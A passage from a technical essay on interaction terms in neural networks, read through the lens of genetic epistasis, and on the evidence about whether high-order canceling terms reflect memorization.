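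2. Repeat the runs with a chosen group of variables flipped, so that masked ones become present and present ones become masked. A coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the flipped variables. After several such flips, the pattern of sign changes identifies the set. The groups come from an error-correcting code, so the method can still identify the set if noise gets some of the signs wrong.
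3. Do the same with two more sets of random patterns, which mix the coefficients differently. Once the method has identified a coefficient, it can subtract it from the other sums that contain it. This may leave another large coefficient on its own, and the process repeats.

With the paper's settings, 1,000 variables require about 38,000 runs. The paper uses Walsh coordinates because an earlier method failed in practice when its AND coordinates amplified noise.

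The method can miss the high-order terms that the Shanghai group describes. Its settings work best for interactions among at most about five variables. It also assumes that a few Walsh coefficients are large, but a ten-way AND has 1,024 equally small ones.

Testing on new masks may not reveal the omission. *SPEX* uses 10,000 random test masks for each input, and each mask hides about half of the variables. Only about ten of these masks would leave all ten variables of the AND in place, so missing the interaction would barely affect the average accuracy. The interaction could still be important for the intact input, where all ten are present.

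*ProxySPEX* needs about a tenth as many runs. It trains a series of decision trees to predict the network's outputs on randomly masked inputs, then extracts their Walsh coefficients. In its sentiment and image-captioning tests, about 200 coefficients matched the accuracy of the full set of trees.

This method also relies on the assumption that a large high-order coefficient usually comes with large coefficients for subsets of its variables. In both tests, removing one variable from the set of a large coefficient left a set that also had a large coefficient more than 80% of the time. However, the researchers checked this on interactions that *SPEX* had already recovered, so the check could easily have missed isolated high-order terms. Parity, an extreme example, has no lower-order coefficients, so a decision tree that chooses one variable at a time has no basis for choosing the first.

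Replication is useful for these methods too. *Epistatic Net allows the sparse spectral regularization of deep neural networks* estimates the Walsh coefficients of a network trained on a fluorescent protein with 236 mutation sites, which have about 10^71 possible combinations. It uses about five million sequences, then repeats the calculation with an independent sample. The two samples give similar first-order coefficients, but this comparison does not test the higher orders.

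Anyone looking for high-order cancellation in a long input therefore still has to choose about ten variables and run the model on every mask of them. A sparse method can help choose them by finding variables that interact strongly at low orders.

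## Reading signs and high orders as geneticists do

A large negative interaction term that has passed the checks for noise can mean that two features work against each other, or that two helpful features help a little less when they occur together. Geneticists distinguish these cases because an effect changes direction only in the first.

### Negative terms and reversed effects

Suppose the output is 0 with neither of two variables, A and B, 2 with either alone, and 3 with both. The interaction term is 3 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −1. Each variable still raises the output in every context, by 2 alone and by 1 when the other is present. If the output is instead 0 with neither, 1 with either alone, and −1 with both, each variable raises the output by 1 alone but lowers it by 2 when the other is present.

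Saona, Kondrashov and Khudiakova (2022) give the standard terms in *Relation Between the Number of Peaks and the Number of Reciprocal Sign Epistatic Interactions*. In magnitude epistasis, one mutation makes another's effect stronger or weaker, while in sign epistasis it reverses that effect. Sign epistasis is reciprocal if each of the two mutations reverses the other's effect. In this section, "simple" sign epistasis means that only one of the two effects reverses.

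| Outputs (neither, A, B, both) | Interaction term | Effect of A without B, with B | Effect of B without A, with A | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 2, 3 | −1 | +2, +1 | +2, +1 | magnitude |
| 0.2, −0.5, 2.0, −1.4 ("not", "good") | −2.7 | −0.7, −3.4 | +1.8, −0.9 | simple sign |
| 0, 1, 1, −1 | −3 | +1, −2 | +1, −2 | reciprocal sign |
| 0, −1, −1, 1 | +3 | −1, +2 | −1, +2 | reciprocal sign |

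In AND coordinates, a variable with an effect of a on its own has an effect of a + I when the other variable is present, where I is the interaction term. The effect reverses when I has the opposite sign to a and is larger in magnitude, so the sign of I alone is not enough to tell whether it reverses.

The cancellation ratio does not show whether sign epistasis is present either. The terms of the ten-way OR cancel almost completely, but it has no sign epistasis, because adding a word never lowers the score. The outputs 0, 0.1, 0.1 and −10 show reciprocal sign epistasis with almost no cancellation (a ratio of 0.96).

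Reversals have a practical advantage over interaction terms because they depend only on which of two outputs is higher. Like the rankings that Crona and colleagues use, they stay the same when we apply any increasing function to the outputs, whereas the sign of an interaction term can change. For example, replacing each output y in the first row with 2^y gives 1, 4, 4 and 8, which changes the interaction from −1 to +1. Reversals also don't depend on the choice between AND and Walsh coordinates, though they do depend on the choice of baseline.

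### Why several peaks require reciprocal sign epistasis

A fitness landscape assigns a fitness to every genotype. Two genotypes are neighbors if they differ by one mutation, and a genotype is a peak if it is fitter than all its neighbors. A population that evolves only by single beneficial mutations stops at the first peak it reaches, even if a higher one exists.

Saona and colleagues outline a proof that a landscape with more than one peak must contain reciprocal sign epistasis. The proof assumes two states per site and no ties between neighbors.

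1. Choose two peaks and consider all the paths of single mutations that connect them. Every path has a lowest point. Pick the path whose lowest point is highest, and call that point m.
2. The genotypes just before and after m on this path are both fitter than m. They differ from each other by two mutations, so exactly one other genotype, m′, is a neighbor of both.
3. If m′ were fitter than m, going through m′ would give a path with a higher lowest point, which contradicts the choice of path. So m′ is less fit than m.
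4. Both m and m′ are therefore less fit than the two genotypes they connect. This is reciprocal sign epistasis.

Saona and colleagues extend this result by proving that the number of reciprocal interactions is at least the number of peaks minus one. In *Multiple peaks and reciprocal sign epistasis*, Dawid, Kiviet and colleagues (2010) studied a real example, a protein that represses a gene by binding to DNA. Its landscape had 19 peaks, with reciprocal sign epistasis at the lowest point of the best paths between two peaks.

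The converse is false, because a third mutation can provide a way around. Here is an invented landscape with mutations A, B and C:

| | Neither A nor B | A | B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| With C | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Without C, a population at fitness 1 is stuck, because A and B are each harmful alone. But it can gain C, then A, then B, and finally lose C, with fitness rising from 1 to 2, 3, 5 and 6. The landscape has only one peak.

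This detour requires a three-way interaction. C raises fitness by 1 on its own and by 3 when only one of A and B is present. With only pairwise interactions, A and B would each add 2 to the effect of C, so C would raise fitness by 5 when both were present, and losing C could not be beneficial. In the table, C lowers fitness by 1 when both are present because the three-way term adds −6.

### Five mutations in an antibiotic-resistance enzyme

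Sign epistasis can block most paths even on a landscape with a single peak. In *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006) studied five mutations in the enzyme TEM-1 β-lactamase that together increase resistance to the antibiotic cefotaxime about 100,000-fold. They built all 32 combinations and measured the lowest drug concentration that stops bacteria carrying each one from growing.

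The five mutations can occur in 5! = 120 orders. Natural selection can follow an order only if every step increases resistance, and 18 orders (15%) meet this condition. The table shows how often each mutation increased resistance across the 16 combinations of the other four.

| Mutation | Raises resistance | Lowers it | No clear effect | Average multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G238S | 16 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
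| E104K | 15 | 1 | 0 | 9.7 |
| A42G | 12 | 0 | 4 | 5.9 |
| M182T | 8 | 3 | 5 | 2.8 |
| g4205a | 8 | 2 | 6 | 1.4 |

Weinreich and colleagues define sign epistasis broadly enough to include mutations that only sometimes help, so they count A42G, although it never clearly lowers resistance. Some of the differences are also statistically marginal. The overall pattern is still clear, but the averages don't show it. For example, M182T nearly triples resistance on average but fails to increase it in half of its contexts.

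The paper gives a physical explanation for the effect of M182T. The mutation G238S makes the enzyme better at breaking down cefotaxime but also less stable and more likely to clump. M182T stabilizes the enzyme and makes it less likely to clump, but slightly reduces its activity. On its own, M182T changes the measured concentration from 0.088 to 0.063 micrograms per milliliter, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. In an enzyme that already has G238S, it raises the concentration from 1.4 to 32.

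The 18 usable orders are not equally likely. Half of evolutionary histories would follow just four of them if every available beneficial mutation had the same chance of spreading, and just two if mutations with larger benefits were more likely to spread. The study covered only these five mutations and one drug, so it doesn't rule out routes through other mutations.

### Detours in GB1

In *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths*, Wu, Dai and colleagues (2016) looked for such routes in the protein GB1. They measured the fitness of about 93% of the 160,000 variants that are possible with 20 amino acids at each of four sites. Fitness here combines how well the protein folds with how tightly it binds an antibody.

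They first restricted each site to two amino acids, as in the TEM-1 experiment. This gave 29 small landscapes in which a variant with four mutations was the only peak. In each, selection could follow between one and 12 of the 24 possible orders for the four mutations. They then sampled 100,000 pairs of mutations from the full landscape and found reciprocal sign epistasis in about 20,000.

Two kinds of routes led around these obstacles. A "conversion" temporarily puts a third amino acid at one of the two interacting sites. At least one conversion worked in more than 40% of the reciprocal cases. A "detour" temporarily adds a mutation at another site, as C did in the invented landscape. Detours worked in fewer than 20% of the cases. Wu and colleagues proved that two of the three possible kinds of detour require higher-order epistasis.

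Higher-order epistasis can therefore help a protein evolve, but detours made up only 0.1% to 3.7% of steps in simulated evolution on this landscape, depending on how selection worked, while conversions made up 17% to 59%. Together, the two kinds of indirect route increased the share of variants that could reach all 15 peaks fitter than the wild type from 34% to 93%. Detours might matter more in a whole protein, because the number of possible detours grows with the number of sites.

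Wu and colleagues also tested how high-order terms affect direct paths by setting those terms to zero in the small landscapes. Ruggedness, a measure based on how common sign epistasis is, did not change consistently. The number of usable direct paths seemed to fall on average, which suggests that the high-order terms had opened more paths than they closed.

Many of the three-way interactions have a plausible physical cause. The side chains at sites 39, 41 and 54 meet in the core of the protein, and beneficial variants were most common when their total volume was about 200 to 300 cubic ångströms. Larger totals overpack the core and destabilize the protein. Whether one large side chain fits therefore depends on the size of the other two. For example, the mutations G41L and V54H have a positive interaction when site 39 holds isoleucine, but a negative one when it holds the bulkier tyrosine or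 tryptophan.

### How much high-order terms shape a landscape

Judging how important high-order terms usually are requires more than a few striking cases. Weinreich, Lan and colleagues (2018) compared 16 published landscapes in *The Influence of Higher-Order Epistasis on Biological Fitness Landscape Topography*, each covering all combinations of three to six mutations. They computed the Walsh coefficients, ranked them by size, and tested whether low-order terms tended to rank highest. This tendency was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 landscapes, and in eight after correction for multiple tests.

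However, many small terms can add up. The study began with a puzzling dataset on six mutations in the bacterial gene for DHFR, an enzyme that the drug trimethoprim blocks. The last column below gives the average share we would expect for each order if every genotype had an independent random fitness. In that case, each order's share would depend only on how many terms it has.

| Order | Share of variance | Significant terms | Share per significant term | Share if fitness were random |
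|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 5 | 5.6% | 10% |
| 2 | 27% | 12 | 2.2% | 24% |
| 3 | 23% | 18 | 1.3% | 32% |
| 4 | 14% | 11 | 1.3% | 24% |
| 5 | 7% | 6 | 1.1% | 10% |
| 6 | 0.7% | 1 | 0.7% | 2% |

A typical third-order term matters much less than a typical first-order term, yet orders three and above together account for 45% of the variance, well short of the 67% expected from random outputs. The same comparison can be made for a network with ten masked variables, where random outputs would put 66% of the variance in orders four to six.

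First-order terms had the highest average influence per term in all but two of the 16 landscapes. Third-order terms had the most influence in data on a hormone receptor, and the single fourth-order term did in data on ampicillin resistance. The 2018 paper suggests that unusually large high-order terms may reflect important mechanisms and could be good starting points for molecular biologists. The researchers took logarithms of growth rates and drug resistance but did not fit a curve to each dataset. Fitting one would probably have reduced the high-order terms.

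High-order terms can also be irrelevant to a particular question. Rotrattanadumrong and Yokobayashi (2022), in *Experimental exploration of a ribozyme neutral network using evolutionary algorithm and deep learning*, measured all 65,536 intermediates between two active RNA enzymes that differ by 16 mutations. They found many paths from one to the other that keep the enzyme working, and concluded that low-order interactions alone might be enough to predict them.

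### Why estimates change from one population to another

Geneticists often cannot build every combination of mutations, so they estimate a variant's average effect from the individuals in a population. This average includes part of the effect of the variant's interactions.

If the outputs are again 0, 1, 1 and −1, and a fraction q of the population carries B independently of A, the average effect of A is 1 − 3q. This is +0.4 if 20% of the population carries B, zero if a third does, and −0.5 if half does. A study would find that A raises the trait in the first population and lowers it in the third, even though the biology is the same in both.

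The share of variance that such average effects absorb depends on the type of interaction and on how often the variables are present. The table compares AND and parity for two independent variables, each present with frequency p.

| Frequency p | Share absorbed, AND: 2p/(1 + p) | Share absorbed, parity: 2m²/(1 + m²), with m = 2p − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 67% | 0% |
| 95% | 97% | 90% |

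The AND formula changes slightly for organisms with two copies of each gene. If the trait is the product of the number of copies at two sites, the additive share of the variance is 4p/(1 + 3p). This matches the simulation results in *Beneath the surface of the sum*, 17% at a frequency of 5% and 80% at 50%. In the simulations of *The long-term effects of genomic selection*, by contrast, average effects absorbed more of the interactions when frequencies were close to 0 or 1. Interactions generated almost half of the genetic variation in these simulations, but a standard analysis attributed only 5% of it to them. Huang and Mackay (2016) conclude in *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis* that a large additive share of the variance is no evidence that genes act additively.

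Greene, Penrod and colleagues (2009), in *Failure to Replicate a Genetic Association May Provide Important Clues About Genetic Architecture*, simulated diseases that depend on two interacting variants. In one example, changing the frequency of one variant by 0.07 cut the chance of replicating the other's effect from 80% to 20%. In some cases, a variant that protected against the disease in one population appeared to increase the risk in another. The researchers chose diseases in which neither variant had an average effect at a frequency of 0.5, so any average effect came from the interaction.

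Duenk, Bijma and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Non-additive Effects on the Genetic Correlation Between Populations*, simulated livestock populations that bred separately for 50 generations. They scored the same animals using the average effects from each population. With levels of epistasis they considered realistic, the correlation between the two sets of scores fell as low as 0.45, even though an animal's full genetic value, including interactions, was the same in both populations.

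Such large discrepancies seem to be uncommon in human genetics. *Hidden structure in polygenic scores and the challenge of disentangling ancestry interactions in admixed populations* (2025) describes an emerging consensus that the causal effects of variants are highly correlated across ancestries. Genetic scores still predict less well in populations unlike the one they were built from, but much of this loss has other causes. For example, a score often uses a marker near the causal variant, and the correlation between the two differs among populations. Interactions matter more in some other systems. *Pervasive context-dependent effects in the genetic architecture of complex and quantitative traits* reports a yeast experiment in which genetic differences explained 95% to 99% of the variation in ten traits, while additive effects explained only 38% to 76%.

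### Looking for reversals in a network

The same calculation applies to the invented sentiment classifier, in which "good" raises the score by 1.8 in reviews without "not" and lowers it by 0.9 in reviews with it. If a fraction q of reviews contains "not", independently of "good", the average effect of "good" is 1.8 − 2.7q. This is +1.53 when 10% of reviews contain "not" and −0.36 when 80% do. The sign changes even though the classifier is the same, and its answers may be right in both collections.

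An additive model trained on the first collection would learn that "good" raises the score by about 1.5 and then fail on the second. Here the interaction term protects against the shift. This is a serious problem for any general claim that large opposing terms make a network fragile, because "not good" has a cancellation ratio of only 0.31.

A sign reversal is more useful than a low ratio because it leads to a specific prediction. With ten variables, each variable has 512 contexts, and its effect in each is the difference between two outputs. This makes the effect much less sensitive to noise than a high-order AND coefficient, which combines many more outputs. If the effect of a patch changes from clearly positive to clearly negative when the leaves are masked, we can predict that the patch will lower the score in photographs without leaves, and check this on real photographs.

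Walsh coefficients help identify variables whose effects depend heavily on context. The average effect of variable i over all masks is 2w({i}), and the variance of its effect is four times the sum of the squares of the higher-order Walsh coefficients that involve i. For "good", this gives an average of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 1.35, which match its two effects of +1.8 and −0.9. Martí-Gómez and McCandlish (2026), in *Inference of fitness landscapes with heterogeneous patterns of epistasis across sites*, derive a more general relationship for interactions of any order. A large variance does not guarantee that the effect changes sign. In a ten-way AND, each variable's effect is 1 in one context and 0 in the other 511.

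A search for reversals in the sign of an effect can miss large changes in its size, so both need checking. In the bird classifier f = 50·x1x2x3 − 49·x1x2x4, the yellow breast (x3) never lowers the score and the green leaves (x4) never raise it, but the effects of x1 and x2 do reverse. When x2 is present, x1 adds 1 to the score if the breast and leaves are both present but subtracts 49 if only the leaves are, and the same holds with x1 and x2 swapped. These reversals correctly predict trouble when a bird without a yellow breast appears among leaves. But in the winter photograph, which has the breast and no leaves, the effect of x1 grows from +1 to +50 without changing sign.

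Masking also gives each variable only two states, like the restricted landscapes in GB1. In use, a variable may take a third state that matters, such as snow in place of leaves, and replacing the leaves with grey may not reveal its effect. Like canceling terms, a reversal matters only if its context occurs in use. *Environmental Dependence of Genetic Constraint* makes a similar point, that sign epistasis constrains evolution only if the mutations involved matter for adaptation.

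Finally, a reversal can be part of how a system is supposed to work. *Sign epistasis caused by hierarchy within signalling cascades* (Nghe, Kogenaru and Tans, 2018) found that sign epistasis arises in a chain of bacterial genes because the best setting for one gene depends on the setting of another. Language has similar dependencies, including high-order ones. In "not only good", the word "only" undoes the effect of "not" on "good". A classifier that handles "good", "not good" and "not only good" correctly could have a positive term for "good", a negative term for "not" and "good" together, and a positive term for all three words together. These terms partly cancel, and removing the third-order term would make the classifier worse.

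## Testing whether canceling terms are memorized

The third-order term for "not only good" helps a classifier with reviews it has never seen, but another third-order term might only reproduce one wrong label in the training set. If canceling terms are a sign of overfitting, many of them should be memorized like the second term, meaning that the network has them only because of particular training examples.

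The direct test is to remove those examples, retrain the network and see whether the terms disappear. The experiments in this section are less direct, and most come from Quanshi Zhang's group.

### The two phases of training

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues measured AND and OR terms repeatedly while training seven networks on images, film reviews and three-dimensional objects. With their initial random parameters, the networks had mostly middle-order terms. In the first phase of training, the middle and high orders shrank and the low orders grew. In the second phase, terms of gradually higher order appeared. The gap between training loss and test loss stayed small during the first phase and widened soon after the second began.

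In *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found the same two phases in nine networks. To study the interactions that return after the first phase, Cheng and colleagues then compared the strength of each order at the end of that phase with its strength later in training. The absolute differences formed a spindle shape across orders, but an order that lost strength would count the same as one that gained it.

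The timing fits the overfitting claim, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because Zhang and colleagues defined the end of the first phase as the moment when the loss gap began to widen. This definition guaranteed that the phases and the gap would coincide. The informative finding is that low orders dominated just before that moment.

A network can also improve on new data while the gap between its training and test loss widens. If the training loss falls from 0.5 to 0.1 while the test loss falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the gap triples. Zhang and colleagues report that test accuracy keeps rising in the second phase. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, split this phase in two. At first the test loss falls more and more slowly while the terms become more complex. Later the gap keeps widening and the test loss may rise. Some of the late, higher-order terms are therefore probably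 useful, although low-order terms also keep developing during this time. He, Zhang and colleagues conclude that terms that do not generalize directly cause the gap, but the fact that both increase during training does not establish that one causes the other.

The curves also leave out the size of the terms. Outputs grow greatly during training, so Ren and colleagues divide the strength at each order by the average over all orders. The resulting curves show how strength is distributed across orders, but not whether gross strength has grown faster than the output, which would make the output more fragile.

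### Why high orders arrive late

Ren and colleagues explain the second phase with a model of how a network learns its terms for one training example. In the model, training chooses the terms that minimize

average of (target output − sum of the terms present)² + σ² · Σ 2^k · I(S)²,

where the average covers all masked versions of the example, k is the order of S, and σ² measures how noisy the network's parameters still are. The factor 2^k comes from the growth of error with order that the section on noise derived. It makes an order-6 term 32 times as costly as an order-1 term of the same size. The model assumes that σ² falls as training proceeds, so high-order terms become affordable only late.

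The model reproduces the measured distributions well. But Ren and colleagues took the target terms from the finished network and chose σ² at each stage to give the best match, which made a good match much easier to get. They also assumed that errors in different terms are independent, although the terms share outputs.

Even if the model is right, it weakens the case that the canceling terms are memorized. The penalty depends on a term's order and size but not on whether the term is correct, so the network would learn a correct sixth-order term as late as a memorized one of the same size.

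In *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show something similar in a real network. They trained a five-layer network to compute a single AND of some of its ten variables, using all 1,024 possible inputs as training data, so the network could not overfit. It learned low-order ANDs directly. For high-order ANDs, it first learned a mixture of low-order terms, then moved to higher orders, and later removed the mistaken low-order terms. A late rise in order can therefore be part of learning the correct function.

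### Comparing training and test images

Zhou and colleagues also compared the terms that networks use on training and test examples. For each class and each set of variables, they averaged the term over the training examples and again over the test examples. At each order, they measured the similarity of the two lists of averages as a ratio. A term with averages of +3 and +2 adds 2 to the numerator and 3 to the denominator, while a term with averages of +3 and −2 adds 0 to the numerator and 5 to the denominator.

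Similarity fell as the order rose, and the group found the same result for other networks in papers from 2024 and 2025. High-order terms are therefore inconsistent, but they need not be memorized. Suppose a term raises the score for some herons and lowers it for others. Its average will be close to 0, and its exact value will depend mostly on chance. Two lists of independent, normally distributed averages with the same spread have a similarity of about 0.17. Comparing two random halves of the training images would show how much of the decline comes from variation between images rather than from the difference between training and test data.

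### Adding noise on purpose

Cheng and colleagues tried to create terms that do not generalize and examined their shape. In one experiment, they added random noise to the parameters of trained image classifiers. In another, they instead added adversarial noise to the image, which shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that changes the output most. In both experiments, the changes in the terms formed a spindle, and stronger noise produced a larger spindle.

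They also developed a way to split a network's terms into a spindle-shaped part and a part that declines with order. They attribute the declining part to features that generalize. Adding noise increased the spindle-shaped part and hardly affected the declining part.

These experiments show that disturbing a network produces a spindle. The overfitting claim depends on the reverse, that a spindle indicates memorized examples. The experiments don't show this, because random changes to the parameters contain no information about any training example. Much of the result also follows from arithmetic, since independent errors in the outputs give AND terms a similar shape.

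Zhou and colleagues found that adversarial noise reverses the signs of high-order terms more often than those of low-order terms. The same caution applies to this related finding. High-order AND terms accumulate more error, but much of it cancels between overlapping terms, so many terms can change sign while the network's output barely changes.

### Wrong labels and random targets

A more convincing way to study memorization is to give the network something it can only memorize, such as the crow labeled "heron". Suppose each of ten patches in the photograph lowers the log odds of "heron" by 1, and the network fits the label by adding an order-10 term of +12. The output is then 2 above the blank score, the gross strength is 22, and the cancellation ratio is 0.09. Masking any one patch removes the order-10 term and leaves the output 9 below the blank score. Memorizing an exception can therefore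 create canceling terms, because the added term has to outweigh the ordinary evidence.

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues gave wrong labels to 0.17% of the training images in the MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs) datasets. The networks used terms of much higher order for the mislabeled images than for the others. This is close to a direct observation of memorization, but the researchers chose which images to mislabel from those with low confidence, so some of the difference may come from the images being unusual.

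Zhou and colleagues trained three kinds of image classifier on the same two collections with 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels wrong. More wrong labels usually led to stronger high-order terms. They did not report cancellation, but their measure partly reflects it. They divided the average size of the terms at each order by the average absolute difference between the intact and blank scores. Multiplying each result by the number of terms at that order and adding the products would give roughly the inverse of the cancellation ratio. So if the low orders did not weaken enough to compensate, wrong labels also increased cancellation.

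Memorized terms should also recur less often in other examples. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues found that the 100 most common terms covered 83.0% of the noticeable terms in photographs of people with eyeglasses and 68.7% of those in 3D models of motorbikes. When *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) added heavy label noise to the training data, a list of common terms covered much less of what the networks had learned.

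The best independent evidence comes from Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2021), in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*. They trained networks on 1,500 examples with 25 input variables and a target of pure random noise, and the networks learned spurious effects, including high-order ones. The researchers measured these effects with the functional ANOVA, so the result does not depend on AND coordinates. Their method fits decision trees of increasing depth to the network's outputs, and it exaggerates high-order effects when given too few outputs. In tests on known functions, using more outputs largely fixed this.

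Memorized noise would naturally end up in high-order terms, because there are so many of them. With 25 variables there are 25 single effects, 300 pairs and 2,300 triples, and some of the triples will fit a random target by chance.

But even if memorized terms are mostly high-order, most high-order terms could still be useful rather than memorized. Suppose 80% of a network's memorized strength and 20% of its useful strength is high-order, and the network has nine times as much useful strength as memorized strength. Then only 31% of its high-order strength is memorized. None of these experiments measures these proportions in an ordinary network trained on mostly correct labels.

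### What dropout suppresses

Dropout is a common training method that sets randomly chosen inputs or internal values to zero at each step. Applied to inputs, it works like masking with a baseline of zero. If each variable drops out with probability p, an AND term of order k survives only when all k of its variables do, which has probability (1 − p)^k. The average output is therefore

Σ (1 − p)^k · I(S), summed over all sets S.

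With dropout at p = 0.5, an order-1 term keeps half its strength on average and an order-4 term keeps 6%. Lengerich and colleagues proved a similar result for the functional ANOVA. They also showed that dropout shrinks training updates to high-order effects by the same factor, so the network learns them more slowly.

In the random-target experiment, dropout weakened all the spurious effects, the high-order ones most. The researchers then gave networks real effects to learn, involving one, two or three variables. Networks with little dropout overfitted massively by relying on high-order interactions. Penalizing large parameters, another common method, suppressed high-order interactions only modestly. When the researchers made the penalty stronger, the networks stopped learning and gave the same output for every input.

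Suppressing high-order interactions helps only if the data have few real ones. Lengerich and colleagues added k extra variables and an artificial class to a collection of news documents. The artificial class was the correct label whenever all k variables were above 0.5. The best dropout rate was 0.375 with one extra variable, 0.25 with two and 0.125 with three. The best rate was 0 for predicting demand for shared bicycles in New York, where the hour, day and week interact.

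Dropout also discourages large opposing terms, whatever their order. The bird classifier f = 50·x1x2x3 − 49·x1x2x4 should output 1 for a photograph with all four features. If each feature drops out with probability 1/2, the mean squared error of f is 307, mostly because one of the 16 possible masks gives an output of 50 and another gives −49. The error of x1x2x3 is only 0.9. Both functions have only third-order terms, so the difference comes from the cancellation. If dropout makes a network more accurate on new data, this could be because it removes high-order terms, because it removes opposing terms, or for some other reason.

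### Confusing samples

To find out which examples acquire the late terms, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept training several networks after the loss gap began to widen. High-order terms of opposite sign appeared on a minority of the training examples, which the paper calls confusing samples, while the terms for the rest changed little.

Many of these were also hard samples, those with the highest average loss during training. This overlap is partly automatic, because a high loss means that the log odds of the correct class are low. If those log odds are close to the blank score, the cancellation ratio is low even when the terms are no larger than usual.

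However, the two groups were not identical. Some hard samples had only a few terms, with little to cancel. Some confusing samples had so many low-order terms favoring the right class that the network classified them confidently. Confidence alone therefore cannot identify every example with strong opposing terms.

The researchers then asked what determines which examples are confusing. They scored each example by the average order of its terms, weighted by the terms' absolute size, and compared the scores from pairs of networks.

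| What differed between the two networks | Confusing samples |
|---|---|
| low-layer parameters | almost completely different |
| training examples, with the same low layers | more similar |
| starting parameters of the high layers, with the same low layers | similar |
| architecture above the low layers | similar |

The low layers are those closest to the input. In ResNet-56, an image classifier, they were the first nine layers. Sharing just the first layer was enough to give two networks similar confusing samples, even though the researchers trained them on separate sets of 1,000 images.

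Memorization does not easily explain this result. If high-order terms stored particular training examples, replacing all the examples should change the terms more than replacing the low layers does. The researchers also computed these scores on test examples, which the networks could not have memorized. However, a network can misapply a memorized term to a new example. The shared low layers also came from an already trained network, so they may have carried over something from its training data.

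The way the researchers measured the terms may explain part of the result. For images, they masked values in an early layer of the network. Changing the layers before that point changes what those values represent, so the terms could differ for that reason alone. This explanation is less convincing for the small text model Bert-Tiny, which showed the same pattern when the researchers masked word representations.

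Either way, a high score depends on both the example and the network. Someone who finds strong opposing terms on one photograph should train a second network from a different random start before concluding that the photograph is unusual.

### Order and cancellation occur together

Zhang and colleagues score confusing samples using only the order of the terms. They say they ignored cancellation because high-order terms that didn't cancel were rare in their experiments. This is a reasonable shortcut for finding confusing samples, but the comparisons cannot show whether order or cancellation matters.

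Cancellation is hard to separate from the order of the terms, because it usually rises with order. Suppose the intact score exceeds the blank score by 10, and the 210 terms of order 6 have an average size of 1. The gross strength is then at least 210, so the cancellation ratio is at most 10/210, or about 0.05. When there are many sizable terms, they have to cancel, or the output would be far larger. There are more sets of middle order than of low order, so the middle-order terms usually cancel more.

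They can still come apart, as examples from earlier sections show.

| | Little cancellation | Heavy cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Low order | features that each raise the score | 50·(age) − 49·(survey year − birth year) |
| High order | ten-way AND | parity |

A fair comparison would use inputs with the same average order and the same difference between intact and blank scores, but different gross strengths. If inputs with greater gross strength depended more on individual training examples, cancellation would predict that dependence independently of order and score difference. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) trains networks to favor particular orders, but this does not show whether cancellation has such predictive value.

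### Two networks trained on separate images

The spindle model can't be used to determine whether an individual term generalizes, but He and colleagues propose a rough test for this. The test is to train a second network on different data from the same source and compute the terms of both networks for the same input. A term passes if it is above the noise threshold in both networks and has the same sign in both.

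The reasoning is that two networks are unlikely to memorize the same quirk from different examples. *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (Gu and Tresp, 2019) provides some independent support. It compared networks trained on true labels with networks trained on random labels and concluded that there is one way to learn but many ways to memorize, though it did not measure interaction terms.

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues applied the test to two copies of the image classifier VGG-16. They trained each copy on a different half of the training images from Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. The table shows how much of the first network's strength came from terms that passed the test.

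| Terms | Share of strength that passed |
|---|---|
| order 1 | over 70% |
| order 6 | 32.75% |
| all positive terms | 42.7% |
| all negative terms | 31.6% |

After eight passes through the training data, most of the strength was in interactions of orders 1 and 2, and the two networks already shared much of it. After 256 passes, the high-order terms were much stronger.

This is the best evidence that high-order terms in ordinary networks generalize less well than low-order ones. But 32.75% of the first network's order-6 strength did pass, probably not by chance. If a fraction q of all possible order-6 terms were above the threshold in the second network, with random signs, about q/2 of the first network's strength would pass by chance. Reaching 32.75% that way would require about two thirds of the possible terms to be above the threshold, and the group's networks usually have far fewer noticeable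 terms than that.

Terms can fail for reasons other than memorization. A term may be just above the threshold in one network and just below it in the other. The two networks may also learn different but equally good rules, especially if they start from different random parameters.

The procedure for separating AND terms from OR terms adds more variation. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, ran it twice on the same sentence and the same language model, BERT, changing only the starting values of the fit. They kept the 100 strongest terms of each type from each run, and only 21% overlapped. This figure counts terms, while the VGG-16 test weights them by strength, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, two runs on the same network can apparently produce sets of terms with little overlap.

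Chen and colleagues solve this by extracting the terms from several networks at once and penalizing only the largest version of each term. This penalizes shared terms less than unshared ones, so the method finds more agreement, some of which it may have created. Plain AND coefficients avoid the problem because they have no starting values.

The test also needs a control in which two networks train on the same half of the images from different random starts. If they share no more order-6 strength than networks trained on different halves, the low overlap between halves comes from the randomness of training. If they share much more, the terms that differ between halves depend on the particular images, as they must if they are memorized.

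The difference between positive and negative terms is harder to interpret, because it could come from the terms' orders rather than their signs. Suppose 70% of low-order strength and 30% of high-order strength passed, regardless of sign. The overall figures would still be 42.7% for positive terms and 31.6% for negative terms if low orders made up 32% of the positive strength but only 4% of the negative strength. Comparing the signs within each order would show whether negative terms generalize less well than positive terms of the same order.

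Terms that two networks learned separately from different images made up 31.6% of the negative strength, so a substantial part of the opposition between terms is probably not memorized. If the total positive and negative strengths were equal, the terms that passed would still have a cancellation ratio of only 0.15. A low ratio on a new photograph therefore does not show that the network is relying on memorized details.

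A term that passes the test can still fail under distribution shift, because both halves of the data come from the same collection. Two networks trained on summer photographs could both learn the green-leaf cue for warblers, and the term for that cue would pass.

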